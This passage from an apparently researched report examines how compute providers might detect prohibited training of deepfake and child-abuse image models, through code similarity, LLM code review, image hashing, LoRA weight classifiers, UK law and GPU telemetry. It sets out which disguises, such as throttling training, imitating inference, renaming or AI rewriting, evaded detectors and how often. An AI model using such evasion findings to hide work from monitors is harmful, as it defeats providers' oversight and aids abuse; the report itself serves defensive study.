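| Original and copy rewritten by GPT-4 | 20–67% | 19–83% |

Without the countermeasures, adding statements to a copy could make it look no more like its original than an unrelated program did. The countermeasures almost eliminated that problem, because one of them undoes this kind of change. They helped much less against restructuring, and their effect on GPT-4's rewrites varied widely between programming assignments. *Same Same But Different* (2025) describes a newer tool that addresses restructuring by converting programs into graphs of how their parts depend on one another, then comparing the graphs. Designing any of these defences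 requires some idea of how the code will be disguised.

### Rewriting by AI agents

GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, and student exercises are small. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, studied newer AI agents that can rewrite an entire project and repair what they break. The agents produced 69 rewrites of six open-source Python projects, and no human edited the code. One project was Deep-Live-Cam, a face-swapping program that works from a single photograph. It doesn't need training on the target's face, so it tests the recognition of deepfake software but not of deepfake training.

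In the first part of the study, five agents made 15 rewrites of Deep-Live-Cam. The initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes and the repairs took another 15 minutes. All 15 versions passed the researchers' tests. Median similarity to the original was 64% for rewrites that kept its layout and 22% for those that reorganised the whole program.

The second part consisted of 54 complete reorganisations across the six projects. Of these, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, and 34 of the 42 also passed the tests. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own original. All nine rewrites of Deep-Live-Cam in this part passed the tests, with a median similarity of 9%. The tests exercised only 20% to 58% of the original code, depending on the project, so some rewrites may have undetected faults.

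The similarity score also varied greatly when the same agent rewrote the same project again under the same conditions. Differences between these repeated rewrites accounted for 61% of the variation in similarity, and the choice of agent accounted for almost none. A provider that tests a detector on only one rewrite of each forbidden program could therefore easily get a recall figure that wouldn't hold for the next set of rewrites. The researchers never told the agents to conceal anything, so the study doesn't measure how well someone could evade a particular detector if they tried.

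Moumoula and colleagues tested whether a rewrite still bears traces of its original, which is a copyright question, and found that imported packages could not show where the code came from. Rewrites kept on average 54% of the original's packages, against 10% for unrelated projects. But when the researchers wrote their own program for each of the same six tasks without copying the original code, those programs also shared 54% of the packages, because the packages reflected the task.

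This result is more useful to a provider than it was for the copyright question, because the provider only needs to know whether a tenant's program swaps faces, not whether it was copied from a particular face-swapping program. The imported packages appear to contain some evidence of that even after a thorough rewrite. It is still unclear how useful the evidence would be, because the unrelated projects were things like a PDF translator and a tool for setting up private networks. Moumoula and colleagues did not include a lawful face-recognition project, which would probably share far more packages with a face-swapper.

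### Language models as code reviewers

A provider can also give a tenant's code to a large language model and ask what the code is for. Unlike a list or a similarity score, this could work on a private program that nobody has seen before. Direct tests on prohibited AI training are lacking, but researchers have done a good deal of work on the related task of finding malicious packages in the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software.

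Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, explain why simple rules do badly at this task. They compare a harmless image-processing package with a malicious one that sends a computer's private information to a stranger. Both encode data and make a web request, using several of the same functions, and three leading rule-based tools flagged both. The packages differ in which data they send and where they send it.

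Guo and colleagues built PyGuard, which gives a language model examples of behaviour that distinguishes malicious packages from harmless ones. They report 99.5% accuracy with two false positives, compared with about 2,000 for existing tools, and 98.3% accuracy on obfuscated code. In real use, PyGuard also found 219 previously unidentified malicious packages. These results are strong, but they come from the system's developers, and about half the packages in their data were malicious.

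Language models without such help are less reliable. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models, whose average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. The models found most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. They spotted suspicious patterns in the code well, but they tended to miss signs that depended on context or the programmer's intent, and they did worse on longer packages. The test of whether a package was malicious used only ten malicious files and 93 safe ones, so missing one malicious file lowers recall by ten percentage points, and the ranking of the models is unreliable. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to choose packages for human review, which seems right for a provider too.

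*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports on a detector in daily use that checked 91,949 new PyPI packages over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. On average, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms a day. Its false-positive rate was under 0.1%, but nearly half of its alerts were wrong because malicious packages are so rare.

Obfuscation affects some of these detectors much more than others. In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), a detector that uses a language model to describe each package's behaviour lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on obfuscated packages, while detectors using conventional machine learning lost between 7 and 23. One rule-based tool's accuracy rose by 26 points, but only because it began flagging almost everything as suspicious. Its false-positive rate rose from 11% to 55%, so a provider that looked only at accuracy would have wrongly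 concluded that obfuscation had improved the tool.

Detectors can also learn from disguised examples. *One Detector Fits All* reports that this made its detector 2.5 times as robust and helped it find 10% more obfuscated packages, but that it performed slightly worse on ordinary ones.

It is less clear how well language models understand disguised code in general. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by asking them to translate short programs into Python and running the translations. The two strongest models succeeded about 90% of the time on obfuscated programs, close to their results on the originals. Some weaker models scored 8 to 12 points lower on the obfuscated code, though one scored higher. Having a model clean up the code first usually didn't help.

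Other tests are less encouraging. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), replacing a program's meaningful names lowered nearly every model's accuracy at predicting its output by more than ten percentage points. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as obfuscation increased, though not steadily, and a few models did best on lightly obfuscated code.

These results are compatible because a model can translate a program line by line without working out what it is for. Providers care about a program's purpose, and in AI code much of the evidence of purpose is in names and comments. For example, a reader can tell what a function is for from the name "swap_face", but not from the matrix multiplications inside it. So I expect renaming to harm a search for forbidden purposes more than it harms translation, though this has not been measured.

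### One script for permitted and forbidden purposes

Research on malicious packages is only partly encouraging for providers. A package that steals passwords contains the instructions for stealing them, so a good enough reader can find the harm in the code. The code of a dedicated face-swapping program also reveals a lot about its use. But a script for fine-tuning a general image model typically takes the names of a picture folder and a base model, then trains in the same way whatever the pictures show.

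Suppose 2,000 tenants run the same popular fine-tuning script, and two of them use it to make sexual images of people they know. If the provider flags the script, it catches both but flags 1,998 others, for a precision of 0.1%. If it doesn't flag the script, its recall is zero. A better fuzzy hash, clone detector or language model can't improve on either result from the code alone, because all 2,000 tenants run identical code, and the provider would have to look at the images to tell them apart.

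## What the training data and the finished model show

The same code can train a LoRA of an actor who has licensed her likeness or of a colleague who knows nothing about it. A provider has to examine the photographs or the finished weights to tell the two models apart. These show only whose face the model reproduces, so the tenant has to provide evidence of consent.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Who can run it | New material | Encrypted material |
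|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Stored images and a list of hashes | A match with a known abuse image, or none | Anyone with readable files and access to a list | No match | No match until the tenant decrypts it |
| Dataset classification | Images and any captions | Scores for nudity, apparent age and so on | Anyone with readable files, most easily a managed fine-tuning service | Recognisable, with errors | No result until the tenant decrypts it |
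| Model description | Title, tags, training records | The stated subject and settings | Anyone with the file or its web page | Depends on the tenant's honesty | Only what the tenant leaves readable |
| Model outputs | The model and some prompts | Images to review | Anyone with the weights and a GPU, where the law allows | Recognisable, if a prompt brings it out | No result without readable weights |
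| Model weights | The weights and, for some tests, the base model | A score for the likely training subject | Anyone with the weights and a suitable classifier | Recognisable, if it resembles the classifier's examples | No result without readable weights |

### How common deepfake models are

The best-known count comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). It found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five of the models were LoRAs. The tag was loose, since at least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

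The researchers also collected 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of downloadable image models, from the sites Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely downloaded models and labelled the rest by hand from their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women.

The researchers generated no images, so both counts depend on what uploaders wrote. The counts therefore miss private models and those with uninformative names, and they include models that nobody intended for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude", although Civitai's rules against sexual depictions of real people gave them a reason to avoid the "nude" tag.

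Twenty photographs, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes can be enough to train such a model, according to the model descriptions and tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues collected. The researchers didn't test this, and some popular models used around 200 images. But if the figures are even roughly right, a provider can't rely on finding a large data set or a long job. It also can't easily tell 20 photographs of one woman from an ordinary holiday album.

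Civitai's own enforcement figures are far smaller than these counts and cover only child abuse. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing five to ten models a month. It has since banned content depicting real people, according to a news report cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Another report cited there put the number of non-consensual models of real people on Hugging Face at 5,000, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 on the site in December 2024. Uploaders may have moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, but the two counts probably used different methods, so the size of any move is unknown.

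### Matching images against known abuse material

A provider can find copies of known abuse images with perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, giving 64 bits. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three bits, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 if each bit were equally likely to match or differ. As with fuzzy hashes, the provider sets the threshold for a match. Systems in real use are more elaborate, but they also compare short hashes, so the provider can check pictures against a list of hashes without holding the abuse images.

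British border officers already use a scan of this general kind. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a tool that checks a phone or laptop against a police database of millions of known files in about 15 seconds. The tool alerts the officer to a match without displaying the image. A compute provider could run a similar check on disks it can read.

According to the factsheet, the scan misses any abuse image that is not yet in the database. This is a serious gap for AI training because new material is now so easy to produce. The American clearing house for reports of abuse material received 67,000 reports about AI-generated material in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before, according to Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*. Offenders can also train models without abuse images. Some optimise models on the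 likeness of a particular child, according to the factsheet, and ordinary photographs of that child would not match anything in the database.

An encrypted file also matches nothing, but the tenant has to decrypt the images before training on them. A provider that controls the operating system can scan them at that point, though one that rents out whole machines normally cannot.

### Classifying a submitted data set

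A managed fine-tuning service can go further, since the tenant hands over the whole data set. An image classifier scores each picture for categories such as nudity or apparent age, and the service needs a rule for turning those scores into one decision about the job. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures and its errors are independent. If the service stops every job with at least one flagged picture, it will stop 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of harmless jobs with 20 pictures. If it requires at least two flagged pictures, it will stop about 1.7%. A harmless set of 1,000 pictures would contain about ten false flags, so the rule must also depend on the size of the set.

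Classifiers can recognise abuse images that aren't on any list of known material, and some tools combine them with hashes. Suriyakumar and colleagues used one such tool, Safer, from the child-safety organisation Thorn, to clean public image collections before training on them, but they don't report how much it removed or missed. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists reliable detection of such material in training data as an unsolved technical problem. Error rates for managed services, which a customer or regulator would most want to know, are not available for comparison.

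For deepfakes of adults, even a perfect nudity classifier would pass the 20 photographs of the colleague, who is fully dressed in all of them. The sexual content can come from the base model or from another LoRA the tenant adds later. A more useful rule would be to ask for evidence of consent whenever a data set consists mainly of one recognisable person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest this for sites that host finished models, and a fine-tuning service could ask before training starts. The rule would inconvenience people training on their own faces, though they could supply the evidence fairly easily.

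### Reading the description or generating images

The person who trained a model usually writes any description that comes with it. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a paper on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 63,288 image LoRAs on a large hosting site. Only 21% contained a detailed account of the training, such as how often each caption word appeared. Another 45% gave little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word, which users type to call up the learned subject. A compute provider may have even less information, because a tenant who never publishes a model has no need to describe it.

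The provider could instead load the model, give it prompts and look at the pictures. This gives direct evidence of what the model can do, but only for the prompts tried, and a model that responds to an unusual trigger word may look harmless without it. Reviewing several images from every model would also be a lot of work, as Civitai reports that users trained hundreds of thousands of LoRAs in a single month. If a model is suspected of producing child abuse images, generating them to check may be a crime.

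### Testing a model without making pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues avoid this by never converting the model's output into an image. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The researchers load the LoRA into its base model, feed in noise with no prompt, and record the numbers inside the network at each step. They then average these numbers over many samples of noise and pass the averages to a classifier.

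Through authorised organisations, the researchers tested the method on 126 real LoRAs specialised for child abuse (18, 34 and 74 for three base models). It detected all of them. For two of the base models, it misclassified under 1% of harmless LoRAs as abuse LoRAs. The highest error rate they report for any group was 4.2%.

The samples are small, however. A detector that misses 15% of such LoRAs would still catch all 18 in a random sample about one time in 20. Very few LoRAs on a large site are made for child abuse, so even a 1% false-positive rate would make most alerts false. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the groups are separable, and don't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

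Africa and colleagues go a step further and never run the model. A LoRA adds an update ΔW to some of the base model's weight matrices. In the simplest case,

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w.

Here x is the input to a layer, and aᵀx measures how strongly that input contains the cue for the learned subject. When the cue is present, the update pushes the layer's output in the direction w, with strength γ. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that needs no GPU, recovers the direction of w from ΔW. Making the update stronger or weaker changes γ but not this direction. Real updates contain several directions, but the strongest one carried nearly all the useful information.

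The researchers trained 957 LoRAs on harmless subjects, such as birds, textures and faces, and measured how well a simple classifier could separate them. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of a category above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averaged 0.976 over seven subjects and was 0.993 for distinguishing between LoRAs of children, young people and adults.

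A detector trained only on age also did not confidently classify any of 627 LoRAs of unrelated subjects, which is what a provider would want. But it confidently classified almost none of 100 LoRAs of people from outside its age data either. Africa and colleagues count that as a success because those LoRAs had no age labels. However, the LoRAs presumably still depicted people of particular ages, so the result may also mean that the detector doesn't recognise age in faces from other sources.

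The more basic limitation is that the researchers used no abuse models, for good legal and ethical reasons. A detector for child subjects would flag a parent's LoRA of their own child, and nobody has shown that it would recognise the combination of children and sexual content. This study's many stand-ins therefore complement the few real examples in the other study.

Simple disguises did little to weaken either method. Adding noise to the weights, rescaling them or storing them less precisely never lowered Africa and colleagues' AUROC for age below 0.97. When they hid the subject behind a trigger word, the AUROC fell to 0.83 overall but stayed at 0.96 for children. They also found two other techniques that were moderately effective against the detector, but withheld the details. Suriyakumar and colleagues also trained a cruder classifier on the raw weights to recognise adult content. Rescaling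 cut its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.83 but did not weaken their noise-based method.

Both methods need a separate classifier for each base model, and both were built for LoRAs. Neither study tested face-swapping programs that train their own complete network, as DeepFaceLab does.

### What UK law allows

Creating child sexual abuse images with AI is a crime in Britain, and testers have not been exempt. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), someone checking a model's safeguards could commit an offence by inadvertently producing an illegal image. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that in the United States even an unsuccessful attempt to generate such material is unlawful, whatever the purpose.

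The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, allows a narrow exception to this. Ministers can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, with conditions, fees and fines for breaking the conditions. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written while the bill was before Parliament, explains this plan, which also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Before generating test images, a compute provider would still need the regulations to be in force and an authorisation of its own.

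The Act also affects providers that only store a tenant's model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* exempts an internet service from the new offence if it stores an abuse-image generator for a user without knowing what it is. Once the service knows, it must promptly remove the model or disable access to it. A separate defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime could help a provider that keeps a suspicious LoRA for analysis. This defence covers possessing the generator, but not making images with it. The official text marks the section as not yet in force, and only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

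It is unclear whether a high score from a weight test would count as "knowing". A cautious provider would disable access and consult a specialist organisation before deleting anything. Scanning creates a duty to act, which gives providers a poor incentive to avoid scanning, but a provider that scans and acts promptly keeps the exemption.

### The objection from privacy

In the earlier example, two of 2,000 tenants were using a popular script to make sexual images of people they knew. To find them from their training data, the provider would also have to scan the other 1,998 tenants' files, which might include medical scans, unreleased products and family photographs. Contracts or data-protection law may forbid this. Checking whose face appears is especially delicate in the EU, where the law restricts using biometric data to identify people.

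Some defenders of scanning would limit it to matching hashes of known files. The border tool, for instance, looks only for known files and downloads nothing. The provider learns nothing about a tenant's other pictures, and a match is strong evidence of a serious crime. But the tenant has to trust whoever controls the list of hashes, since the same software could search for any picture. Hash matching also misses new material.

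Another answer is to scan only on managed fine-tuning services. Tenants of these services give their data to the provider, which can describe the checks in its terms before they upload anything. This seems a reasonable place for classifiers, whose mistakes expose innocent people's pictures to human reviewers. But a tenant with something to hide can rent a machine elsewhere, and may need it for only 15 minutes.

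Staff can test a model's weights without looking at anyone's pictures, but the test is still a search of private work. It works because staff can learn from the weights what the tenant trained on, and they can do so just as easily when the model is lawful.

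## Recognising training from hardware readings

A provider can learn about a job without opening the tenant's files, because GPUs draw power, fill their memory and heat up differently depending on the work. Many providers already record these readings to keep their machines running. Renaming functions or encrypting photographs on disk changes the readings little, since the GPU still has to do the same arithmetic. At best, the provider can infer from the readings that a job is training a model, but not who is in the photographs.

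### Precedents from mining and from a university cluster

Researchers tried this approach on cryptocurrency mining first. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues used hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title), which count events inside a processor, such as failures to find data in its fast memory. They recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second on two laptops, while mining 11 cryptocurrencies and while running 11 ordinary tasks, including a video call, a game and 3D rendering. A random forest distinguished mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other, and five seconds of readings were enough.

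Accuracy stayed above 99% when the researchers trained the detector on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on another, since every Bitcoin miner has to repeat the same calculation. However, a detector trained on one model of processor did not work on another. Gangwal and colleagues also acknowledged that a miner could hide by mining less intensively or adding other work, but noted that this would cut the miner's earnings.

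*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) detects mining malware from system calls. It shows that a simple limit on processor use fails because some of this malware keeps its use at or below the level of ordinary server programs. CryptoGuard first checks approximate counts of the system calls on each virtual machine, then examines the order of the calls that individual processes make. On 123 samples of real malware, its F1 scores, averaged over two kinds of neural network, were 96.1% for the first phase and 92.3% for the second. The better network reached 96.7% in the second phase. Monitoring took 0.06% of processor time. The first-phase test was fairly easy because the researchers trained the detector on the early part of each five-minute recording and tested it on the last part, so the test contained no new programs.

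Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, applied the idea to AI. They released readings from 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster that trained 26 types of neural network. Given one minute of seven GPU readings from the middle of a job, the best detector identified the network type correctly 93% of the time. The best result using the first minute of a job was 83%, possibly because programs load and prepare data in similar ways whatever they go on to train.

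Every job in the MIT data was a training job. The results therefore show that GPU readings contain information about the network a job is training, but not whether a detector would distinguish training from other work.

### Recording training, inference and other work

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests that question directly. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Tajdari at the University of Virginia. They were mainly interested in international agreements that would restrict very large training runs, but they also considered a tenant hiding training from a cloud provider.

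Their detector uses nine readings from NVIDIA's standard monitoring software:

- how busy the GPU's processor is
- how busy its memory is
- how much memory is in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the processor's clock speed
- the memory's clock speed
- data sent to the rest of the computer
- data received from it.

Taking these readings once a second does not measurably slow the job, and the monitoring software does not need access to the tenant's code, weights or data.

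The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to a data-centre chip with 192 GB, and used up to eight GPUs at once. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were neither. This last group included scientific simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs. The researchers designed 421 of the training runs to look like something else. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of under three minutes each.

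### Why one snapshot is not enough

The simplest detector would take a reading from a GPU at one moment and flag the job if the reading fell in the range typical of training. Rahman and Tajdari tested this using arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a GPU performs for each byte it moves to or from memory.

A short calculation shows how inference can end up in the same range as training. Suppose a layer has n × n weights of two bytes each, and the GPU puts a batch of b tokens through it. That takes about 2bn² operations. The GPU has to read 2n² bytes of weights, and if the batch is small compared with n, the inputs and outputs add little. So

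arithmetic intensity ≈ 2bn² / 2n² = b operations per byte.

Training has a high intensity because it puts a large batch through each layer at once. But inference does the same when it classifies many pictures together, or when a language model processes a long prompt. The intensity is low when a language model generates its answer, because it produces one token at a time and rereads the weights for each.

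Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on one data-centre GPU, and 101 of them (35%) produced hardware readings in the range typical of training. Some language models processing prompts produced almost the same readings as training. A provider that flagged all work in this range would wrongly flag all 101, and no threshold would separate the two kinds of work where their readings overlap. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the share could be much lower on an ordinary platform.

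### Turning readings into a decision

The detector measures how the readings change over a time window, usually 30 seconds. It computes 166 features, or summary numbers, from each window. Of these, 117 are statistics such as the mean, the maximum and the spread, with 13 computed for each of the nine readings.

Another 15 features measure autocorrelation, which is how strongly a series of readings resembles itself after a delay. For readings x₁, x₂ and so on with mean m, the autocorrelation at a delay of k seconds is

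r(k) = Σ(xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ(xₜ − m)².

For example, suppose a GPU's power draw alternates between 300 and 500 watts every second. The mean is 400, so each reading is 100 above or below it. Neighbouring readings always fall on opposite sides of the mean, so r(1) is close to −1. Readings two seconds apart are always equal, so r(2) is close to +1. If the power varied at random, both would be near zero.

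Many training steps take a fraction of a second, so one reading a second is too slow to follow them individually. The detector has to rely on slower patterns, such as the pauses some programs make between passes through the data. The remaining 34 features cover these patterns, along with how quickly memory use levels off, how often the GPU falls idle, and how different readings relate to each other. Combinations of features evidently matter, because a model that only adds up weighted features reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for the random forest the researchers chose.

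The version of the detector proposed for real use classifies work in two stages. It first uses every feature to determine whether the work is machine learning, which tends to use a lot of memory and power. If so, it distinguishes training from inference using only how the readings vary, not their absolute levels.

Leaving out the levels helps the detector work on different GPUs. When running the same program, a large GPU might swing between 300 and 500 watts and a small one between 75 and 125 watts. The absolute swings differ by a factor of four, but the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.25 for both (100/400 and 25/100). Leaving out the levels also means that a tenant can't pass the second stage just by matching the power level of an inference chip.

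With two stages, a mistake at either one can spoil the result. If each stage recognised 99% of training jobs, the two together would recognise about 98%. When Gangwal and colleagues identified mining first and the currency second, the combined accuracy on one laptop was 97.3%, lower than for either task alone. Rahman and Tajdari do not report separate error rates for their two stages.

### How accurate the detector was

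Across all runs, including disguised ones, the detector had an accuracy of 98.2%, a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The researchers kept all the windows from each run together, so the detector was never tested on a run it had trained on, though it may well have trained on other runs of the same program. When they held out whole programs, using only undisguised work, accuracy averaged 97.6%. This small drop suggests that the detector was doing more than recognising familiar programs.

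The method was still 98.15% accurate with five-second windows, so a provider could recognise a ten-minute fine-tuning job long before it finished.

These rates apply to 30-second windows, but a provider has to make decisions about whole jobs. An hour-long job contains 120 separate windows, so with a false-positive rate of 3.06% per window, the detector would wrongly flag about four windows in a typical permitted job. If the errors were independent, a provider that acted on any flagged window would act against 1 − 0.9694¹²⁰ ≈ 98% of permitted hour-long jobs, while a provider that acted only when most windows were flagged would almost never act against a permitted job.

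The errors are probably not independent. An inference program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next, and taking a majority does not correct a mistake that the detector repeats all hour. The study does not report the false-positive rate per job, which could be far below 3% or close to it.

Several figures of 100% in the study are hard to reconcile with the main results. For example, Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy for new, undisguised work on familiar GPUs. But they disguised only training, so every false positive behind the 3.06% rate must have come from undisguised work. The 100% figures may count whole runs or cover a different selection of runs, but the study doesn't explain the difference. A provider would do better to plan around the less favourable figures.

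The same caution applies to the test on unfamiliar hardware. The researchers trained the detector on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% on every model except NVIDIA's B200, for which the study gives 99.8% in one place and 99.4% in another. Many of the same programs had presumably run on the other GPUs, so the test did not measure how well the detector handles new programs on new hardware.

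Varied training data seems to make this possible. Detectors trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, which is worse than chance if the two classes are equally common. Detectors trained on one data-centre GPU scored above 90% on other data-centre models. These results fit what Gangwal and colleagues found when they moved a detector to a different processor, so a provider should not build a detector from recordings of one machine.

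### Finer counters and their cost

A provider could collect much more detailed readings than these nine. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for finding out why code is slow. A GPU runs a job as a sequence of many small programs called kernels, and the tool can count the operations each kernel performs and the data it loads.

Wave uses these counts to check the size of a model during inference. According to the paper's public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, the researchers tested it on three GPU models, using claimed sizes 25% too high or too low. A customer who pays for a large model could use such a check to find out whether the provider is secretly running a smaller one. The code also tests whether Wave can enforce an upper limit on size when someone restructures the model to appear smaller.

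Collecting this much detail slows the job considerably. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave's method adds 1,200 to 5,300% to a job's running time, so a ten-minute job would take between 2 hours 10 minutes and 9 hours. Nsight Compute is meant for debugging, and it often has to run a kernel several times because the GPU can count only a few things at once. The page for Wave's code describes how to measure the slowdown but gives no figures, so this range is second-hand.

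Rahman and Tajdari also credit Wave with 87 to 93% accuracy at distinguishing kinds of inference. This figure doesn't show that nine coarse readings beat detailed counters at recognising training.

A provider might use the finer counters for spot checks instead of continuous monitoring. If it examined one second's worth of work every ten minutes, even the worst slowdown would add only 53 seconds, or about 9%. The sample would probably reveal a backward pass directly, since training programs run particular kernels for it. But Xu and colleagues built Wave for a different purpose, and a provider would need evidence that such a short sample was reliable before using it against a tenant.

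### Training in disguise

Rahman and Tajdari spent much of their study on training disguised as something else. In each of several rounds, they invented new disguises to defeat the current detector, then retrained the detector on the results and sometimes gave it new features. The table shows the share of disguised training that the detector recognised in the first four rounds. Each range runs from the most successful disguise to the least successful.

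| Round | Kind of disguise | Detector trained on no disguises | Detector from the previous round | Disguise in the training data | Disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | – | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other software | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
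| 4, one GPU | Combining several disguises | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Disguising training shared between GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |

Training a detector only on ordinary jobs is not enough, since one disguise in the second round escaped detection completely. Once the researchers had included a disguise in the training data, the detector recognised it every time. This shows that a provider can deal with a disguise after recording it, provided that somebody notices it first. The overall recall of 98.9% comes from data full of disguises that the detector had already seen, so it may not reflect how well the detector would recognise a new one.

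The held-out results better reflect the situation of a provider facing a new disguise. For the 14 groups of single-GPU disguises in these four rounds, the detector recognised an average of 93.8% of the training. But evaders don't pick disguises at random. If a tenant found the one that the detector recognised only 59% of the time, the average would overstate the provider's chance of detecting that tenant's training. A tenant who can't test disguises against the detector has to guess which one that is. In a fifth round, the detector did much worse against some disguises made by evaders who knew its inner workings.

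Even the held-out results may be too optimistic about entirely new kinds of disguise. When the researchers held out one disguise from the third round, the detector could still train on the round's other disguise, which also made training look like inference. The second-round detector, which had trained on neither, recognised only 48 to 57%. In the fourth round, the third-round detector recognised at least 71%, so training on many disguises does seem to help with new ones. However, the same two researchers created all the disguises, and an outsider's might resemble them less.

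Disguising the training also slows it, but Rahman and Tajdari do not report by how much for each disguise. Without those figures, it is hard to say which of the successful disguises a tenant would be willing to use.

Training on several GPUs is harder to hide because the GPUs normally have to combine their results after each step. For a model with seven billion weights, the calculated changes take up 14 GB at two bytes each, and the GPUs have to exchange data on that scale repeatedly. The researchers say the detector learned to recognise this traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the detector must have recognised side effects of the exchange, perhaps in the power or memory readings.

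Rahman and Tajdari consider single-GPU training much less important than multi-GPU training, which makes sense for rules about the largest AI models. Single-GPU training matters more for deepfakes. If 20 photographs and one graphics card are enough to train a model of a particular person, hardly anyone making such a model needs a second GPU, so the detector's best results don't apply to them.

### Testing the energy argument

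Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the detector an advantage. Because of the backward pass, training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, or closer to twice as much with LoRA. An evader can redistribute this energy use or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it without giving up the training.

Total energy, like a count of operations, can't identify training by itself, because a provider doesn't know how many tokens a job has processed.

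What it can do is limit how much training a tenant could have done. If a GPU has used E joules and needs about e joules per operation, the tenant can't have trained a model with N parameters on more than about

D = E / 6Ne tokens.

The ten-minute job from the start of the report trains a one-billion-parameter model at 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the GPU draws 700 watts, each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹² joules and the whole job takes 420,000 joules, or about 0.12 kilowatt-hours. The formula correctly gives ten million tokens. Because the job uses so little electricity, a limit of this kind won't make a small fine-tuning job stand out.

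If the tenant trains only a quarter of the time, the ten-minute job takes 40 minutes, and the average power used for training falls from 700 watts to 175. The training uses the same total energy, but that energy is spread across four times as many readings and mixed with whatever else the GPU does. To hide the training this way, the tenant has to wait an extra half hour and pay a larger bill.

At the largest scale, that slowdown is prohibitive. At a quarter of the speed, the three-year run of 10²⁶ operations on ten thousand GPUs would take nearly thirteen years, or need forty thousand GPUs to finish in the original time. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguises which dilute the training are uneconomic for frontier models, and these figures support that conclusion. The slowdown is much less of an obstacle to someone fine-tuning an image model on a few photographs, who can easily wait a few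 more hours.

It is unclear from the experiments how much energy readings help in practice. In the third round, the researchers added features for cumulative energy and for how power and memory use move together. Detection of new disguises improved in the fourth round, but by then the detector had also trained on more examples, and the researchers report no comparison without the energy features. They also cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference drew less power than training. This difference helps with ordinary jobs, but it is little evidence about a tenant who deliberately keeps power use down.

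### Conditions the tests did not cover

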